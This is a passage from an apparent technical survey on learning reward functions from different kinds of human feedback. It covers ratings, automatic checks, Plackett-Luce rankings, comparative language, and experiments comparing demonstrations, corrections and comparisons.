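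An instruction usually fits many behaviours, and the formula helps to narrow them down through what linguists call pragmatic reasoning. Suppose someone tells a robot not to go into the water. Standing still and walking round the pond would both obey the instruction. If the person wanted the robot to stand still, that behaviour might have a reward of 3 and walking round a reward of 0. "Stand still" would then have a value of 3, while "don't go into the water" would average 1.5, so the person would choose the second phrase only 18% of the time. If the person wanted the robot to walk round, the rewards would be reversed and they would choose it 82% of the time. Hearing "don't go into the water" therefore multiplies the odds that the person wants the robot to walk round, rather than stand still, by about four and a half.

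Comparative language, such as "go faster" or "stand up straighter", describes a change to behaviour the person has just seen. It can reveal the reason for a preference. If clip A is both faster and more upright than clip B, choosing A in a comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. Suppose instead that the person watches only B and can say either "faster" or "more upright". Each phrase stands for a version of B with that one change. If the extra speed is worth 2 and the better posture 1, the formula predicts that the person will say "faster" 73% of the time.

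The loss is still logistic in this example, but it applies to two clips that may not exist. The system must determine what "faster" means for this robot and what a faster version of B would look like. This problem of matching words to behaviours, called language grounding, replaces the problem of choosing a second clip.

### Scores fix a level, but it may be the wrong one

When the feedback is a score, each query shows a single clip, and the usual loss is the squared error between the score and the reward model's total for that clip. The optimiser can stay the same. Unlike a choice between clips, a score indicates the absolute level of reward, so it seems to remove the unknown constant in the reward that can keep an agent from finishing its task.

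But the zero of a rating scale is a convention. In the earlier grid example, each step on a smooth tile had a true reward of −1, and the agent should have walked straight to the goal. If a person rates a two-step clip on smooth tiles 6 out of 10, the fitted reward is 3 per step. Walking to the goal in four steps then earns 12, and circling for 100 steps earns 300. Every rating from 1 to 10 is positive, so an agent trained on these totals earns more the longer the episode lasts, whatever it does.

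Squared error also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 9 to 10. A designer who doubts this can treat the ratings as ordered categories and learn the boundaries between them. Suppose a clip gets "fair" if the person's noisy impression of it falls between 0 and 2, "poor" if it falls below and "good" if it falls above. With logistic noise, a clip with a reward of 1 gets "fair" 46% of the time and each of the other two grades 27% of the time. If we add 5 to the reward and to both boundaries, the percentages stay the same. As with comparisons, then, ratings fitted this way don't determine the reward's zero point, and the loss depends on an assumed curve.

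People may also change their standards as the agent improves. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished an agent based on how well it did relative to their expectations. For example, a robot that walks three metres earns praise from a person who expects two, but a reprimand once that person expects four. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat the reprimand as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. Relabelling doesn't solve this by itself, because the old grades used to fit the reward model are no longer consistent with the new ones.

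### Automatic checks

A program can check the answers to some tasks, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code on a set of tests. The LeetCode experiment in the last section used the share of tests passed as the reward. When a program computes the reward, there is no human choice to model, so the designer needs neither a likelihood nor a reward model and can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

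Developers can use the same optimiser as they do with comparisons. Suppose a language model writes eight answers to a problem, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the other six get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. This calculation is the same whether the rewards come from a checker or from a reward model fitted to comparisons.

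Choosing queries now means choosing problems. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so it is largest for problems the model solves half the time. The same factor appears in the information from a comparison.

Because the check doesn't change, the reward for a stored answer never goes out of date, which removes one objection to off-policy learning. The main limitation is that the check covers only part of what people want. For example, a program may pass every test and still be impossible to maintain.

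### Rankings of several items

A person who sees four clips can put them in order instead of choosing between two. The standard model for this is the *Plackett-Luce model*, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If the items in order of preference have rewards r₁, r₂, …, r_K, the probability of the whole ranking is

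P = the product, for j = 1 to K, of e^(r_j) / (e^(r_j) + e^(r_(j+1)) + … + e^(r_K)).

With two items, the Plackett-Luce model of rankings is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. With three items A, B and C whose rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the person picks A first with probability 67% and then B over C with probability 73%. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore 49%, and its loss, the negative natural log of that probability, is 0.72.

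The alternative is *rank-breaking*, which splits the ranking into pairs and applies the logistic loss to each. Here the pairs are A over B, A over C and B over C, with probabilities of 73%, 88% and 73%. Their product is 47%, close to the 49% above. The two differ because rank-breaking treats the three comparisons as independent, which allows circular preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In this example, it assigns 13% of the probability to such circles, which a ranking can't contain.

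As Tang and Feng explain in *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with human feedback, collected rankings and split them into all possible pairs. Many academic studies have a reward model score several answers and keep only the best and the worst. Much of the pairwise data for language models is therefore pairwise by the designer's choice. Tang and Feng propose training a language model directly on rankings and other multi-way choices, using a method that includes DPO as a special case. DPO extends easily to rankings because all the answers have the same prompt, so the normalising term cancels here too.

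A ranking can carry more information than a single choice from the same options. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compares the two in a driving task and a lunar landing game, with 25 queries each. Ranking the options led to faster learning than picking the best one, and ranking three options did as well as picking the best of five. This is about what we would expect, since there are six ways to rank three options and five possible answers when picking the best of five.

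### How much a longer ranking helps

Earlier theory failed to show any benefit from ranking more items. In several results, the guaranteed error even grew with the length of the ranking. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a better bound. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features and that people follow the Plackett-Luce model. In each of *T* rounds, the system receives a prompt, chooses up to *K* answers and gets a ranking of them. If it always shows *K* answers, the final policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

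d / √(TK),

apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the size of the weights. Moving from two answers to eight halves this bound, which would otherwise take four times as many rounds.

Ranking saves rounds but not necessarily human effort. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, so sorting them can take 16 or more pairwise comparisons. However, the person reads only eight answers, compared with 32 for 16 separate queries. Lee, Yi and Oh also prove a lower bound for any algorithm proportional to d/(K√T), under which rankings of eight could need as few as one-sixteenth as many rounds as pairwise comparisons.

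Their algorithm chooses which answers to show by extending the optimal design rule for pairs. It starts with the most informative pair and adds answers one at a time, as long as the average uncertainty within the set doesn't fall. With rank-breaking, it measures that uncertainty by applying the rule for pairs to every pair in the set and dividing the total by the number of answers.

Lee, Yi and Oh tried both losses and found that rank-breaking was faster to compute and performed better, even though their theory assumes that the data follow the Plackett-Luce model. The exact likelihood is therefore not always the best choice in practice. It can be preferable when there are very many items, because rank-breaking then produces so many pairs. *HALO* (2025) uses the Plackett-Luce loss to learn from rankings of a robot's possible actions at each time step. Splitting a ranking of 100 actions would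 produce 4,950 pairs.

Rankings don't require a different optimiser. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to rank the behaviour of a simulated robot arm. The system still uses SAC, with an early exploration stage like PEBBLE's, partly so that its results can be compared with those of earlier systems that learned from pairwise comparisons.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

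In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran the largest side-by-side test of feedback types covered in this section. They used ten simulated environments, six with moving robots, one with a robot arm and three with driving. For each environment, they collected 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps from agents at different stages of training. They then generated six kinds of feedback, using a program that had access to the true reward and using expert agents trained on that reward.

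| Feedback | How the program produced it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | It sorted the clips' discounted returns into ten bands of equal width | Squared error |
| Comparison | It preferred the clip with the higher return and left out near-ties | Logistic |
| Demonstration | It preferred an expert's clip to random behaviour | Logistic |
| Correction | It preferred an expert's clip to the original from the same starting state | Logistic |
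| Description | It gave the average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | It preferred the cluster with the higher average reward | Logistic |

Metz and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each kind of feedback, froze it and trained new agents on it. The main text describes training with PPO, and an appendix also covers SAC. In each environment, they reused the optimiser settings from training the experts, so they didn't tune them for any particular kind of feedback. They averaged the results over five datasets.

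Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did best with Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. With Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, every kind did considerably worse than training on the true reward.

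The learned rewards that most resembled the true reward didn't reliably produce the best agents. Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections had the lowest correlation with the true reward, yet the Humanoid agents trained on rewards from demonstrations performed nearly as well as the experts. In Ant, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that accuracy alone doesn't make a reward model effective for training.

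Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the feedback. Rewards learned from descriptions were the least affected, while those learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents, especially when the feedback was corrections. The researchers suspect that errors on nearly equal pairs keep the reward model from scoring them too far apart.

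Shrinking the dataset hurt comparisons less than ratings and descriptions. The test was somewhat unfair to ratings and descriptions, because Metz and colleagues computed the bands and clusters from the full dataset and then discarded part of the feedback. Still, it suggests that the results with 10,000 items may not apply to a designer who can collect only 700.

Descriptions probably succeeded more because of how much the program revealed than because of their format. Ten thousand clips of 50 steps contain 500,000 steps, so each of the 10,000 clusters covers about 50 of them. Each description gives the average true reward for one cluster of similar steps. Together, the descriptions form a rough table of the reward function the designer was trying to learn. No one could expect a person to provide 10,000 such averages accurately.

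The demonstrations have a similar problem, since they came from agents trained on the true reward. A designer who needs human feedback has no such agents, and collecting 10,000 human performances would cost far more than 10,000 choices. Metz and colleagues also modelled errors as simple random noise, and they acknowledge that real people may have other biases. Their experiments show that an optimiser can learn from any of these formats, but these limitations mean they can't show which format is best for people.

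### When comparisons narrow the reward most

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about comparisons in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proving that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible rewards than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer can convey it with as few examples as possible.

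Comparisons can provide all the information in a demonstration of the best behaviour, and more. Suppose three routes from the same starting point have rewards of 3, 2 and 0. A demonstration of the first route shows that it is at least as good as each of the others. Comparisons can establish the same two facts, so any reward function that fits all the comparisons also fits the demonstration. Comparisons can also show that the second route is better than the third, which demonstrating the first route does not.

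A correction compares the original trajectory with a corrected one that starts from the same state, so corrections never rank behaviours with different starting states. An emergency stop only compares continuing a trajectory with standing still at some point on it.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that people never make mistakes, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the designer can ask about any two trajectories, including pairs that start in different places. Larian and colleagues also assume that at least one of the extra comparisons contains something new, since otherwise the two sets of possible rewards could be the same.

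As Skalse and colleagues argue, uncertainty about the reward matters only if it changes what the agent should do. In the example, the ranking of the two worse routes doesn't matter unless someone blocks the best one or moves the robot elsewhere. This helps to explain how the rewards learned from demonstrations in Metz and colleagues' experiments could be unlike the true reward and still train good agents.

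In a small grid with two features, Larian and colleagues measured the share of possible rewards that remained after between 1 and 20 random queries. Demonstrations did best, leaving the smallest share at every number of queries, and comparisons came close only after about 15. The measurements stop before comparisons overtake demonstrations, although Larian and colleagues describe this as happening as the number of queries grows. They also count queries rather than the time each one takes, which favours demonstrations.

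Whatever kind of feedback people give, a single environment can leave part of the reward undetermined, as in the simulator where the robot never slips. Larian and colleagues therefore choose the environments first and the queries second, each time adding the one that rules out the most remaining candidate rewards. They tested this on two sets of 50 grid environments, with ten of each set held out for evaluation. Agents trained this way did almost as well as possible in the held-out environments, while those trained on randomly chosen queries fell further short.

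The random queries also produced an exception to the theoretical order. In grids with lava, emergency stops did better than comparisons because people would stop the robot just before it entered the lava, whereas two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. Weaker feedback can thus be more useful when it comes at the right moment. However, the choice of environments and queries depends on a teacher who already knows the true reward, so it doesn't give an ordinary designer a ready-made acquisition rule.

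### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

Designers can also mix kinds of feedback. When the answers are independent given the reward, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities from their formula, which is equivalent to adding the losses. Each kind of feedback has its own β, so a careful demonstration can count for more than a hurried click. If these values are wrong, the less reliable source can outweigh the better one.

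The designer can also use the formula to choose which kind of feedback to ask for next. For each kind, the designer calculates how much the answer is expected to reveal about the reward, as with the mutual information rule for pairs, and allows for the time it takes. In an experiment on small grids, Jeon and colleagues used a related rule that picks the question expected to rule out the most rewards. Over ten rounds, with 50 different true rewards, demonstrations were the better choice at first and comparisons later. Using both produced a more accurate final reward than demonstrations alone, and reached that accuracy in fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

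Collecting demonstrations before comparisons makes sense because the first demonstration rules out many rewards at once. Later demonstrations tend to repeat what the earlier ones revealed, while the designer can choose comparisons that address whatever is still uncertain. Ibarz and colleagues used the same order for Atari games in 2018, as did the 2019 work on driving and lunar landing. But in the grid experiment, the simulated people made no mistakes, and neither kind of feedback took more effort than the other.

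Jeon and colleagues also give an example of a robot arm that has to move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. The designer first writes a reward that works in two training set-ups, but many other rewards would produce the same movements there and bad ones elsewhere. Adding one improved trajectory and then one comparison leaves only rewards that lead to the right movement in all four set-ups tested. This is only one selected example, but it shows how a handwritten reward can serve as evidence about the intended reward instead of as the final objective.

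Mixing kinds of feedback doesn't always help. Metz and colleagues put the outputs of their six reward models on a common scale and averaged them. On HalfCheetah, the average matched the best single kind of feedback, but on Walker it did no better than a typical one. In an earlier trial on HalfCheetah, corrections did worst on their own, and every mixture of two kinds that left them out beat both of its components.

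The table below compares the main kinds of feedback. Where it lists "any" optimiser, off-policy methods need to relabel stored rewards if the reward model changes during training.

| Feedback | Usual loss | What the designer chooses to ask | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Logistic loss on the difference in reward | Which two behaviours to show | Any, or direct training as in DPO |
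| Score | Squared error, or a loss for ordered categories | Which behaviour to show | Any |
| Demonstration | Loss for a choice among all possible behaviours, or for copying actions | Which situation to perform in | Any, or imitation without reinforcement learning |
| Ranking | Plackett-Luce loss, or logistic loss on each pair | Which behaviours to show, and how many | Any, or direct training as in DPO |
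| Correction | Logistic loss, with the corrected behaviour preferred | Which behaviour to correct | Any |
| Comparative language | Loss for a choice among phrases | Which behaviour to comment on | Any |
| Automatic check | None, because the program supplies the reward | Which tasks to practise | Any, with no relabelling |
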